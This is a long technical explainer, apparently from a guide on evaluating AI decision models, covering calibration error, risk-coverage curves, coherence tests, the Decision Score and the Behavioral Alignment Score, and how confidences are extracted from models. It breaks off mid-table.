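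*TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, accordingly calls for comparing a model's ECE with what a perfectly calibrated model would score on a sample of the same size. Guo, Deng and colleagues made this comparison in *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which used Jev to detect failures such as flattery and deception in other models' responses. Jev's median ECE per benchmark was 0.168, compared with 0.074 expected by chance from a perfectly calibrated model. With only about 160 cases per benchmark, the error expected by chance is too large to ignore, but it doesn't explain all of Jev's ECE.

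More bins make the problem worse, because each bin holds fewer answers. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), the bias of a closely related measure fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers. One proposal it cites sets the number of bins to the cube root of the number of answers, so eight times as many answers would justify only twice as many bins.

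A tester with several data sets must also decide whether to pool all the answers or to compute an ECE for each set and average them. Deußer and colleagues compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an open text-writing model, on 22 sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Model | ECE, all 279,925 answers pooled | ECE, average of 22 data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.028 | 0.061 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.063 | 0.068 |

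Jev's calibration error is less than half of Qwen's when all answers are pooled, but the two are nearly level when the error is averaged across data sets. Pooling gives larger data sets more weight, and three of them supply 63% of the answers. On the largest, a reading test in 122 language varieties, Jev's error was 0.015 and Qwen's was 0.081.

Pooling can also hide errors that cancel out. Laya was overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 5 on those with three to five. Its pooled ECE was 0.073, but the average over question types was 0.143. But that average gives the 25 yes-or-no questions as much weight as the 681 multiple-choice ones, even though an ECE computed from so few questions is noisier. Pooling suits users whose questions come in the same mix as the benchmark's, and such users are probably rare. If a leaderboard publishes the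 ECE and the number of questions for every data set, users can apply their own weights.

### Risk-coverage curves

For deferral, the order of the confidences matters most, since the program should pass on the answers that are likeliest to be wrong. A *risk-coverage curve* measures this order. Coverage is the share of answers the program acts on, and risk is the error rate among them. The tester sorts the answers from most to least confident and recalculates the risk after adding each one. The usual summary is the area under the curve (AURC), which *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines as

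AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

where R_i is the error rate among the i most confident answers. Lower is better. Where answers tie, *ShiftGuard* (2026) takes the average over every order in which they could come.

Model A's risk is 0.20 for the first five tickets the program acts on, then climbs to 0.30 as it adds the other five, for an average of 0.24. Models C and D don't order the tickets, so their risk is 0.30 throughout. Model E puts its worst tickets first and averages 0.36. Model B has the same average as Model A, because raising every confidence without changing the order doesn't change the curve. AURC therefore doesn't measure overconfidence, and a user who relied on it and set the threshold at 0.75 would lose twelve minutes with Model B.

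Laya, for example, returns two numbers as confidence. One is the probability of the chosen option, and the other measures how concentrated the probabilities are over all the options. Khan and Misri found an ECE of 0.072 for the first and 0.307 for the second, but the AURC was almost the same, at 0.187 and 0.197. Either number would do for picking the riskiest tenth of the answers to check by hand, but only the first is roughly right as a probability.

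The area also depends on accuracy, since a model with more errors has a higher curve however well it sorts them. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a ratio that corrects for this. The ratio is 0 for a random order and 1 for an order that puts every error last. Models A and B score 0.27, Models C and D score 0, and Model E scores −0.27.

Two models with the same accuracy can differ widely in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Jev and Qwen3.8-27B were similar, however, when Deußer and colleagues tested them on ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each got 74% right overall. Among the half of its answers with the highest confidence, Jev got 86.9% right and Qwen 88.0%. Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller open model, got 53.9% right overall and only 63.2% in its most confident half.

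### Confidences with few values

Some researchers plot the same information as the accuracy of the remaining answers as the program rejects more of the least confident ones. A larger area under this accuracy-rejection curve is better. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, showed that how testers draw the curve can reverse a ranking.

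The text-writing model Qwen3-32B classified texts from four data sets. When it wrote its confidence as a percentage, it used only eight different values for 872 film reviews and gave exactly 95% for more than half of them. With a confidence threshold, a program could reject 23.6% of the answers and be right on 97.9% of the rest, or reject 39.7% and be right on 98.7%, but no threshold gave a rejection rate between those two.

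A tester has to interpolate between these points to compute the area. Linear interpolation joins them with a straight line, which assumes thresholds that don't exist. Stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy flat until the next real threshold. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the program rejects everything, so linear interpolation especially inflates the area for a model with few distinct confidence values.

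Model D has only one measured point, 70% accuracy with nothing rejected. The area under a straight line from there to 100% accuracy with everything rejected is 0.85. Model A has a second measured point, 80% accuracy with half the tickets rejected, and its area is 0.825. Linear interpolation therefore ranks Model D, which has no discrimination, above Model A, which has some. Step interpolation puts Model A first, with an area of 0.75 against 0.70 for Model D.

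Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same reversal among five ways of obtaining confidence from Qwen3-32B:

| Source of the confidence | Area, linear | Area, stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
| Stated percentage | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Stated percentage for the better of two guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Average of four stated percentages | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
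| Probability of the label as the model's next word | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

Four sampled answers can produce only a few levels of agreement, so agreement benefited most from linear interpolation. Without it, agreement fell from first place to last of four with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which the last method wasn't available. The three researchers also found linear interpolation, or something close to it, in the published code of several earlier studies, often because a general-purpose scikit-learn function interpolates this way. Decision models return much finer probabilities, so a leaderboard that used this function would overstate the performance of the text-writing models it compared them with.

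### Tests that need no correct answers

All these measures need an answer key, which takes work to produce and contains errors. The laws of probability allow some checks without one. If a model gives a probability of 0.80 that a customer wants a refund, it should give 0.20 that the customer doesn't. If it gives 0.50 instead, the two probabilities add up to 1.30, and at least one of them must be off by 0.15 or more, whatever the customer wants. Researchers call this agreement *coherence*.

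*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev and Qwen3.8-27B on 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For every label, the researchers asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not, which produced 480 pairs of probabilities that should each have added up to 1. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen's were off by 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities, and by 0.293 when the researchers instead measured the probability of "yes" as its next word. With the second method, Qwen answered no to both questions in 196 of the 480 pairs.

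Variation between identical requests accounts for only about 0.013 of Jev's 0.064. Extreme probabilities, which leave less room for a miss, don't explain Jev's lead. On 253 pairs where the two models gave similar probabilities to the first question, Jev missed by 0.028 and Qwen by 0.257. The study didn't test ordinary rewording, so some of the misses may come from sensitivity to phrasing rather than negation.

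The same data show a calibration error even without the correct answers. Since exactly one of the three labels always applies, their probabilities should average one third. Jev's averaged 0.38, so the three added up to 1.14 instead of 1. Li and colleagues advise against treating separate yes-or-no answers as one distribution. A multiple-choice question avoids the problem because its probabilities always add up to 1.

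*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) extended the idea to 50 relations and ranked 21 open decision models by how often their probabilities satisfied them. The published ranking is based on 1,200 tests, which use invented cases from twelve fields, such as customer support and logistics. A model passes a test if its probabilities miss the relation by no more than 0.05. For example, 0.80 for a refund and 0.25 for no refund just passes, because the two add up to 1.05 instead of 1. If reversing the order of three options changes their probabilities from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14, the model fails, because 0.08 of the probability has moved from the first option to the other two.

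| Group | Relations | Example of what should hold | Average score of 21 models | Score of a uniform model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | 15 | Reordering the options changes nothing | 74.0 | 100 |
| Batch independence | 5 | Other questions in the request don't affect the answer | 97.1 | 100 |
| Probability measure | 17 | A statement and its negation add up to 1 | 36.8 | 47.1 |
| Logical order | 10 | "A and B" is no likelier than A | 75.1 | 100 |
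| Choice set | 3 | Removing an option keeps the others in proportion | 75.5 | 100 |

The overall score is the average of the five group scores, and the models scored from 56.5 to 83.9. They did worst on negation. When a question began with a formula like "Is it false that the answer to the following question is yes?", they passed 7% of the tests. With natural negations they passed 42%, so clumsy wording explains part of the failure.

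The last column shows a model that ignores the text and gives every option the same probability. It scores 89.4, more than any of the 21 real models, although its accuracy of 39.8% is no better than guessing. Its probabilities stay equal when options are reordered or removed. It fails only where the meaning of the options matters. If a tester merges two of four options, the merged option should get 50%, but the uniform model gives each of the three options 33%. Its lead doesn't depend on the weighting of the groups. If all 50 relations counted equally, it would score 82, and the best real model, Open-Jev-9B, would score 75.

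Coherent models can also assign high probabilities to wrong answers. If a model gives 0.97 to "this ticket is for billing" and 0.03 to "this ticket is not for billing", the two probabilities sum to 1, as the law of negation requires, even if the ticket is about a software fault. A coherence check can prove that some of a model's probabilities are wrong, but not that any of them are right.

Coherence tests do find faults that accuracy scores miss. Bespoke-Nimble-9B was among the three most accurate models in Feng's ranking, at 89.1%, but came fifteenth for coherence. When the tester reversed the order of the questions in a request, the model's answers stayed the same in only 4% of tests. A benchmark that always sends its questions in the same order would not detect this.

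A developer could raise a model's coherence score by flattening its probabilities towards equality, without changing its top answers or accuracy. The Brier score over all options would reveal this. It is 0.602 for the uniform model and between 0.145 and 0.541 for the real models.

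## How does the Decision Score combine accuracy and confidence?

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranks decision models by one number that rewards both right answers and honest confidence. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Introducing the Artificial Analysis Decision Index v2*, announced this Decision Score on 8 November 2026. Each question scores

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

where p is the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, and c is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over a whole benchmark, the average of c is the accuracy and the average of (p − c)² is the Brier score of the chosen answer, so the Decision Score is 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score).

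| Confidence in the chosen answer | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 87.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 99.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

Right answers score at least 50 and wrong ones at most 50. Raising confidence from 0.9 to 1 adds only half a point to a right answer but takes 9.5 points from a wrong one. (Models rarely come near the first row on a single question, because the most probable of four options always has a probability of at least 0.25.)

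### What a model should state

Suppose the chosen answer has a real chance q of being right. It scores 50 × (2 − (1 − p)²) with probability q and 50 × (1 − p²) with probability 1 − q, which gives an average of

50 × (1 + q − [q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²])

The square bracket is the expected Brier score, which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q), as derived earlier. Substituting that gives

expected score = 50 × (1 + q² − (p − q)²)

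The last term is zero only when p = q, so the score is proper for the chosen answer. Overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size lower the score equally on average. If q is 0.7, stating either 0.9 or 0.5 lowers the expected score by two points. The q² term also rewards a model that reports p = q for choosing the most likely option, which the Brier score alone does not.

The five models that sorted the same ten support tickets, with seven right answers each, score as follows:

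| Model | Confidence on tickets 1–5 and 6–10 | Decision Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.60 | 75.0 |
| D | 0.70, 0.70 | 74.5 |
| E | 0.62, 0.78 | 73.4 |
| B | 0.97, 0.90 | 72.0 |
| C | 1, 1 | 70.0 |

A model that always reports 100% confidence, such as Model C, has a score equal to its accuracy, because its right answers score 100 and its wrong ones score 0. An honest model scores 50 × (1 − q)² points higher, which is 12.5 points when q is 0.5 and 0.5 points when q is 0.9. Confidence therefore affects the score most on hard questions.

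Raising accuracy by one percentage point increases the Decision Score as much as lowering the Brier score by 0.01. Artificial Analysis gives an example from AA-Paperclip, its benchmark of 1,500 private documents. Clef got 36% of the documents right with a Brier score of 0.27, and a model called Celeris-1.1 Decision got 24% right with a Brier score of 0.15. Both models have a Decision Score of 54.5.

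Each document in AA-Paperclip has 15 questions and counts as right only if all 15 answers are right. The benchmark calculates p by multiplying the 15 probabilities, which magnifies small errors in confidence. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time on each answer, independently, but its stated confidence is 99%. This lowers its score by 0.02 points on a single question. On a document, the real chance of 15 right answers is 0.97¹⁵ = 0.63, but the stated chance is 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, which lowers the score by 2.6 points. Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if errors are independent. If a model's mistakes cluster in a few difficult documents, the product will be too low on average even when every probability is calibrated.

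### What guessing earns

A model that guesses at random among K options and honestly states 1/K has an expected score of 50 × (1 + 1/K²).

| Options | Honest guesser | Guesser that claims certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5 | 50 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 25 |
| 10 | 50.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 1 |

A calibrated model averages at least 50 even if it knows nothing, so a Decision Score of 60 is much less impressive than 60% accuracy on most benchmarks. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses at random and reports 50% confidence averages more than 60. How good a score is also depends on the question type. A score of 80 is 47% of the way from guessing with honest confidence to a perfect score on yes-or-no questions, and 57% of the way on questions with four options.

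The index also has a Symmetry Score for consistency under rewording, which Artificial Analysis corrects for chance by replacing p with (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K). The Decision Score has no such correction. This doesn't directly favour any model, since all of them face the same questions. But a perfect answer scores 37.5 points more than honest guessing on a yes-or-no question and 46.9 points more on a question with four options, so yes-or-no questions influence an average somewhat less than their number suggests.

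### Averaging over every threshold

Artificial Analysis describes the Decision Score as the payoff of acting on answers above a threshold and passing on the rest, averaged over every possible threshold. The description is correct if acting at threshold t earns 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, or c − t for short. As shown earlier, these payoffs average out over all thresholds to half the difference between accuracy and the Brier score. Multiplying by 100 and adding 50 turns that into the Decision Score. For a single answer, the integral stops at p because the program defers at higher thresholds:

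score = 50 + 100 × ∫₀ᵖ (c − t) dt

On this reading, a model whose answers the program never uses scores 50. A model that scores below 50 would do its users more harm than good, averaged over all thresholds.

Counting every threshold equally is a choice about how much weight each kind of user gets, though Artificial Analysis presents the average as a way to avoid choosing a single cutoff. If a check takes one minute and a mistake wastes m minutes, the right threshold is 1 − 1/m. Half of the thresholds between 0 and 1 are therefore right for users whose mistakes waste less than two minutes, 90% for users whose mistakes waste less than ten, and only 1% for users whose mistakes waste more than 100. On yes-or-no questions, confidence in the chosen answer is never below 0.5, so a program with a threshold below 0.5 acts on every answer, and that half of the average depends only on accuracy.

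Real programs usually have one threshold, and their developers may not have thought about it. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) tested six decision models on finding errors in 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent. They report that the services flag a log by default when the probability of an error reaches 0.50, and that many people keep this threshold without checking whether it suits their task. They give the example of a hypothetical model that assigns an error probability of 0.40 to every log with an error and 0.10 to every log without one. A threshold of 0.30 would classify every log correctly, but the default would miss all the errors.

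This imaginary model gets a low Decision Score. It always answers "no error", with a confidence of 0.60 when there is an error and 0.90 when there isn't. If half of the logs contain an error, it scores 65.8, barely above the 62.5 of a model that guesses at random and reports a confidence of 0.50. A user with some labelled examples could set a threshold between 0.60 and 0.90 and classify every log correctly. The Decision Score measures how useful the probabilities are without adjustment, so it can badly underrate a model whose probabilities need only a simple correction.

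### A user who acts only above 0.95

Suppose a check takes one minute and a mistake wastes 20, so the threshold is 0.95. Compared with checking, acting on a right answer saves one minute and acting on a wrong one loses 19. Three models each answer 100 questions. Model F's stated confidence is 0.90 on every question, and it gets 90 right. Model G gives the same answers with a stated confidence of 0.96. Model H's stated confidence is 0.98 on half of the questions, where it gets 49 of 50 right, and 0.70 on the other half, where it gets 35 right.

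| Model | Accuracy | Decision Score | Minutes saved at a threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 90% | 90.5 | 0 |
| G | 90% | 90.3 | −100 |
| H | 84% | 86.3 | 30 |

Model H ranks last, even though it is the only one that helps this user. Model F is calibrated, but its confidence is never high enough for the user to act on its answers. Model G is slightly overconfident, which lowers its leaderboard score by 0.2 points and loses the user 100 minutes.

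The Decision Score doesn't capture this because thresholds above 0.95 contribute so little to it. An answer at full confidence scores 50 points more than an unused answer if it is right, and 50 points less if it is wrong. Thresholds above 0.95 account for only 0.125 points of that gain and 4.9 points of that loss.

A small difference in confidence can determine whether a program stops a mistake. In a test by the developer Markus Eisele (*LangChain4j Decision Models*, 2026), a user asks for a refund of exactly 19 cents, and the proposed action is a refund of €19. A small local decision model rated the match between the request and the action at 0.936. Eisele's program allowed the refund because its threshold was 0.90. A threshold of 0.95 would have stopped this mistake but not a similar one rated 0.96. The Decision Scores of the two mistakes, 6.2 and 3.9, differ only slightly.

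Medical statisticians had a similar dispute about the Brier score. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compared tests and prediction models in four common clinical situations and argued that the Brier score was misleading in all of them. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, accept that the standard score gives weight to thresholds that no doctor would use. They propose averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds. The tester moves every probability outside the range to its nearest end, calculates the Brier score, and subtracts the score a perfect forecast would get after the same treatment. This bounded score is proper but not strictly proper, because two probabilities below the range lead to the same action and get the same score.

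Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer risk. Doctors recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is high enough, but guidelines put the threshold anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers had trained one of the models with a focus on the 2% threshold. That model had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. When the score covered only thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, the same model had the best score, at 0.000545 against 0.000662.

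Restricting the Decision Score's integral to thresholds from 0.95 to 1 likewise puts Model H first, Model F second and Model G last. The people who run a public leaderboard can't know how much each reader would lose from a wrong answer, so averaging over all thresholds is a reasonable default. But they could easily publish scores for several ranges as well, because the calculation needs only the answers and probabilities they already have.

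### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a score that punishes confident mistakes much more. The Behavioral Alignment Score also averages over thresholds from 0 to 1, but acting on a right answer always earns 1, and acting on a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). This is the penalty from Kalai and colleagues' 2025 proposal. Adding up the thresholds below p gives

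BAS = p if the answer is right
BAS = p + ln(1 − p) if it is wrong

Higher scores are better, and a model that the program never uses scores 0. The expected score is p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope is 1 − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive below p = q and negative above it. The expected score is therefore highest only at p = q, so BAS is strictly proper too.

BAS and the Decision Score differ only in their unit. If a check takes one minute, BAS is the average number of minutes saved per question. The Decision Score divides those minutes by the minutes lost to a mistake, 1/(1 − t), before averaging, where t is the user's threshold. It therefore counts a minute lost by a user with a threshold of 0.99 only a fiftieth as much as one lost by a user with a threshold of 0.5. Wu and colleagues let testers choose how to weight thresholds, and prove that any positive weights keep the score proper.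 With the weights 2(1 − t), BAS equals (Decision Score − 50)/50. Both scores reward honest confidence, so the choice between them depends on which users' mistakes should count most.

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Decision Score | BAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5 | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | −1.40 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | −3.62 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | −8.21 |

BAS also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If q is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers BAS by 0.130 and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.047, whereas the Decision Score deducts two points in both cases.

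The scores disagree about Model F and a new Model J, which assigns 100% confidence to all 100 of its answers and gets 95 right. Model J's BAS would be minus infinity if Wu and colleagues didn't cap confidence at 0.9999.

| Model | Right answers | Stated confidence | Decision Score | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 90 | 0.90 | 90.5 | 0.67 |
| J | 95 | 1 | 95.0 | 0.54 |

Model J wins on the Decision Score because it is right more often, and loses on BAS because of five mistakes made with total confidence. If its confidence had been 0.95 every time, its Decision Score would have risen only to 95.1, but its BAS would have risen to 0.80. The BAS ranking also depends on the cap. With a cap of 0.99, Model J's BAS would be 0.76, and it would win on both scores. BAS doesn't solve the problem for a user who acts only on answers with confidence above 0.95. Model H's BAS is 0.62, still lower than Model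 F's, because most of the thresholds used in BAS are lower than that user's.

Wu and colleagues asked twelve language models for an answer and a confidence on three benchmarks. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, every model had a positive BAS, between 0.39 and 0.76. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, every score was negative, between −0.48 and −3.86, so on average users would have been better off ignoring every answer. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are now old, so the results are probably more useful for understanding the score than for judging current models.

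On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium were almost level on accuracy (19.4% and 20.2%), ECE (0.681 and 0.688) and AURC (0.75 and 0.74). But Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26, because Llama made more of its mistakes at close to full confidence. Much of Llama's low score came from how the researchers asked for confidence. When they asked for three candidate answers with probabilities, its BAS rose to −0.25.

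A score that a few answers can change so much needs a large benchmark. On the mathematics competition AIME, Grok-3 Mini solved 85% of the problems and GPT-oss-120b solved 75%, but GPT-oss had the better BAS, 0.57 to 0.48. With 60 problems, one wrong answer at the cap lowers the average by 0.14, more than the gap between the two models. The Decision Score is much steadier, since one wrong answer lowers the total by at most 50 points, or the average of 60 questions by at most 0.8.

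BAS also ranked the results much as the log score did, because mistakes made with near-certainty dominate both. Both scores are better suited to uses where a single mistake does serious harm than to sorting support tickets.

### Accuracy minus Brier as a training reward

More than a year before the Decision Score appeared, *Beyond Binary Rewards* used a rescaled version of the same formula to train models. Its reward for each answer is c − (p − c)², which is the Decision Score minus 50, divided by 50. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents this reward as a drop-in replacement for the usual right-or-wrong reward. Developers who use it are training their models directly for the Decision Score.

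Damani, Puri and their colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The last column of the table shows Decision Scores calculated from their published results.

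| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Decision Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 43 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 63 |
| Accuracy minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 71 |

The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards gave a confidence near 100% almost every time, so its Decision Score is the same as its accuracy. The new reward removed most of the calibration error but lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Results on mathematics problems were similar, with an ECE of 0.10 instead of 0.26 and almost the same accuracy.

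Most of the improvement came from the new reward. The researchers also told the models to reason about their uncertainty before stating a confidence, but this instruction only lowered the ECE of the right-or-wrong model from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without the instruction.

A separate experiment tested whether the log score would work as well as the Brier score. The model had to predict the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws, but it could give an invalid answer with 0% confidence instead. With the log score, it did so nearly every time, which made its calibration perfect and its accuracy zero. With the Brier score, it kept predicting and got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, where good answers were easier to find, the model did not default to invalid answers with the log score, and its accuracy of 59.5% and ECE of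 0.07 were only slightly worse than with the Brier score.

The gains varied with the model and the questions. The same training cut the ECE of another small model, OLMo-2-7B, from 0.38 to 0.09, but cut the newer Qwen3-8B's only from 0.36 to 0.23. On six data sets that the first model had not trained on, its ECE was 0.21, less than half the right-or-wrong model's 0.46 but seven times its own ECE on the questions it had trained for.

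## Where does a benchmark get each model's confidence from?

The Decision Score needs a probability for every answer. A decision model returns one, but a text-writing model normally returns only text, so a tester comparing the two has to find another way to get a probability for the text-writing model's answers. The method the tester chooses can change a model's score even when its answers stay the same.

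| Source of the confidence | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities in a decision model's reply | Whatever the developer built the model to return | Outsiders often can't see how the developer produced them |
| Label probabilities | How likely the model is to write each label next | Close to 1 after written reasoning, even for wrong answers |
| Confidence stated in text | The percentage the model writes when asked | A few round numbers make up most of the answers |
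| Agreement among repeated answers | How often the model gives the same answer again | A mistake that the model makes every time looks certain |
| Default of 1 | Nothing | Every answer counts as certain |

### The numbers in a decision model's reply

The natural choice for a decision model is its highest option probability, but a tester can easily use the wrong number. Parikh (2026), in *To Make, or to Buy*, asked Jev how enthusiastic the writer of a one-line review of some curly fries was. Jev gave Lukewarm a probability of 0, Happy 0.51 and Thrilled 0.49. The highest probability was therefore 0.51, but the reply also had a "confidence" field with a value of 0.27. Simon Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, also describes Jev's multiple-choice answers as a confidence score plus a probability for every option.

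The 0.27 fits the formula (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), which Artificial Analysis uses to correct its Symmetry Score for chance, and is clearly not the probability of the chosen answer. With three options and p = 0.51, the formula gives (0.51 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.265. One reply can't confirm that Jev uses this formula. A tester who took the field for a probability would make Jev look badly underconfident. If Happy has a 51% chance of being right, using 0.27 instead of 0.51 lowers the expected Decision Score by 50 × 0.24² = 2.9 points. The open decision model Laya has a similar second number, whose ECE was four times that of Laya's actual probabilities.

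Jev's reply also shows the effect of rounding to two decimals. Counting Lukewarm as 0, Happy as 1 and Thrilled as 2, the printed probabilities give an average level of 0.51 + 2 × 0.49 = 1.49, but Jev returned 1.48, so it must calculate the average from probabilities with more decimals. Lukewarm's probability can't be exactly 0, because the average would then be at least 1.485 and round up to 1.49.

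This rounding hardly affects the Decision Score, because it moves a probability by at most 0.005, which lowers a calibrated model's score by about a thousandth of a point. Under the log score, if the service rounds a probability of 0.004 to 0 and that option turns out to be right, the penalty is infinite unless the benchmark clips the probability. Rounding also limits users with very high thresholds. If a check takes one minute and a mistake wastes 1,000 minutes, the threshold is 0.999, but 0.996 and 0.9999 both appear as 1.00, so the user can't tell which one is below the threshold.

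Decision models sometimes return a probability of exactly 0 or 1 for a yes-or-no question. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, asked OpenAI's decision model whether an image with the file name "two-pelicans" contained any mammals, and got 0.0. According to Willison's notes of 11 November, relayed by Owen (2026) in *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification*, Jev and OpenAI's model both return 1.0 or 0.0 for such questions, while Google's Gemini Decision 1 returns graded values. For a video of a stomping robot, Gemini Decision 1 gave 0.92 for both a robot and the USA, 0.08 for France and about 0.05 for a dragon.

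However, Jev doesn't always return 0 or 1. On the support ticket that Jevals tested in September, Jev gave 0.89 for "needs a reply today" and 0.07 for "wants a refund". The most likely explanation is that Willison's questions were easy and the services rounded probabilities very close to 0 or 1, though a later version of Jev may also behave differently.

Stating a confidence of 0.92 instead of 1 lowers Gemini's score only slightly when the answer is right, from 100 to 99.7, and raises it from 0 to 7.7 when the answer is wrong. Stating 0.92 therefore gives a better average whenever fewer than 96% of the answers are right. Choi and Yu call Gemini's decisions "calibrated", but four questions about one video aren't enough to test that. Owen gives a more useful practical warning that a program that checks for exactly 1.0 would treat Gemini's 0.92 as a no.

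Even unrounded probabilities may not be comparable between requests. In *A model that cannot say the wrong word*, Gubsky (2026) describes a tool that uses decision models to find relevant passages in documents, and advises users to compare probabilities only within one answer until they have run their own measurements. Comparisons within one answer are enough for finding passages. Replacing a text-writing model with a decision model raised Gubsky's measure of how many relevant passages reach the top five from 0.588 to 0.740. But 0.80 has to mean the same thing in every request when a user applies a threshold or a benchmark scores thousands of requests with one formula.

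### The probability of a label

A tester can get option probabilities from an ordinary language model through label-probability classification, one of the older techniques behind decision models. The tester lists the options in the prompt as A, B, C and so on, and asks the model for one letter. The tester then reads the probability of each letter as the next token (a word or part of a word), ignores all other tokens, and rescales the letters' probabilities to add up to 1.

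The rescaling can make a model look confident in one answer even when it was unlikely to write any of the answer letters. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.09, "B" 0.01 and everything else 0.90, because it was about to start a sentence. After rescaling, A has 0.90 and B has 0.10.

In *Build your own decision model*, Tahir (2026) builds a small decision model this way and warns that, without further training, the numbers probably reflect the model's certainty about the next token, not its chance of being correct. The two can differ for many reasons. For example, a model may prefer the letter A whatever answer it stands for.

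Tahir's warning holds for only some models. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) tested label probabilities on Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters. They numbered the options, made the reply start with "Best answer: [" and calculated the probability of each possible ending, such as "1]" or "12]". The closing bracket distinguishes "1" from the start of "12". This method works with any number of options, whereas letters run out at 26.

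The table shows results on 231 questions from the public benchmark JevBench (not Feng's coherence test of the same name). All three methods use the same unmodified model.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Number labels | 81.4% | 0.057 |
| Letter labels | 80.5% | 0.061 |
| Written answer | 81.4% | not available |

Taking the answer from label probabilities was no less accurate than letting the model write it, and the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. The small difference in ECE between numbers and letters means little, because with only 231 questions even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of a few hundredths. Giving every written answer a default confidence of 1 would have raised the ECE to 0.186, more than three times as high, with the same number of right answers.

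The way a tester reads the labels can also change which answer scores highest. On a group of other benchmarks, the same model got 78.6% of answers right with number labels and 75.4% with letter labels. Another method is to ask the model about each option separately, without showing it the alternatives. According to Li and Wagle, this method's accuracy on JevBench was about five points lower than that of methods that show all the options together. It works especially poorly for questions that require comparing options, such as which of several descriptions fits best or whether none of them does.

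Calibration also varies with the model. Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, had an ECE of 0.278 with number labels. Training it on a mixture of classification, reasoning and long documents lowered this to 0.118. But training a model for one narrow task can worsen its calibration on general questions. When Li and Wagle trained the larger model only to recognize what customers want, its ECE on JevBench rose from 0.057 to 0.134 and its accuracy fell by 6.5 points.

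Some companies don't give customers access to these probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues couldn't use the method with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example. A benchmark that includes closed models may have to use different methods for different models, and part of any difference in their scores could then come from the methods.

### After the model has reasoned

Accuracy on JevBench rose to 94.8% when Li and Wagle had the same four-billion-parameter model reason in text before choosing, but reasoning also changes what the label's probability measures.

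Suppose a model reasons about the bounced payout ten times, and assigns the ticket to billing seven times and to the technical team three times. Each time, it gives a probability of 0.99 to the label it has just argued for, because hardly any other label could follow that reasoning. Averaged over the ten attempts, the probability of billing is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70. A tester who looks at only one attempt sees 0.99 for whichever team the model chose, and misses the uncertainty that shows up as disagreement between attempts.

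Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, studied this in three open Qwen3 models. They trained each model on 500 examples in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to output the correct label directly. In reinforcement learning, it wrote out its reasoning and earned a reward of 1 if the final label was right and 0 if it wasn't. Confidence was the probability of the final label. The smallest model had these results on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge:

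| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
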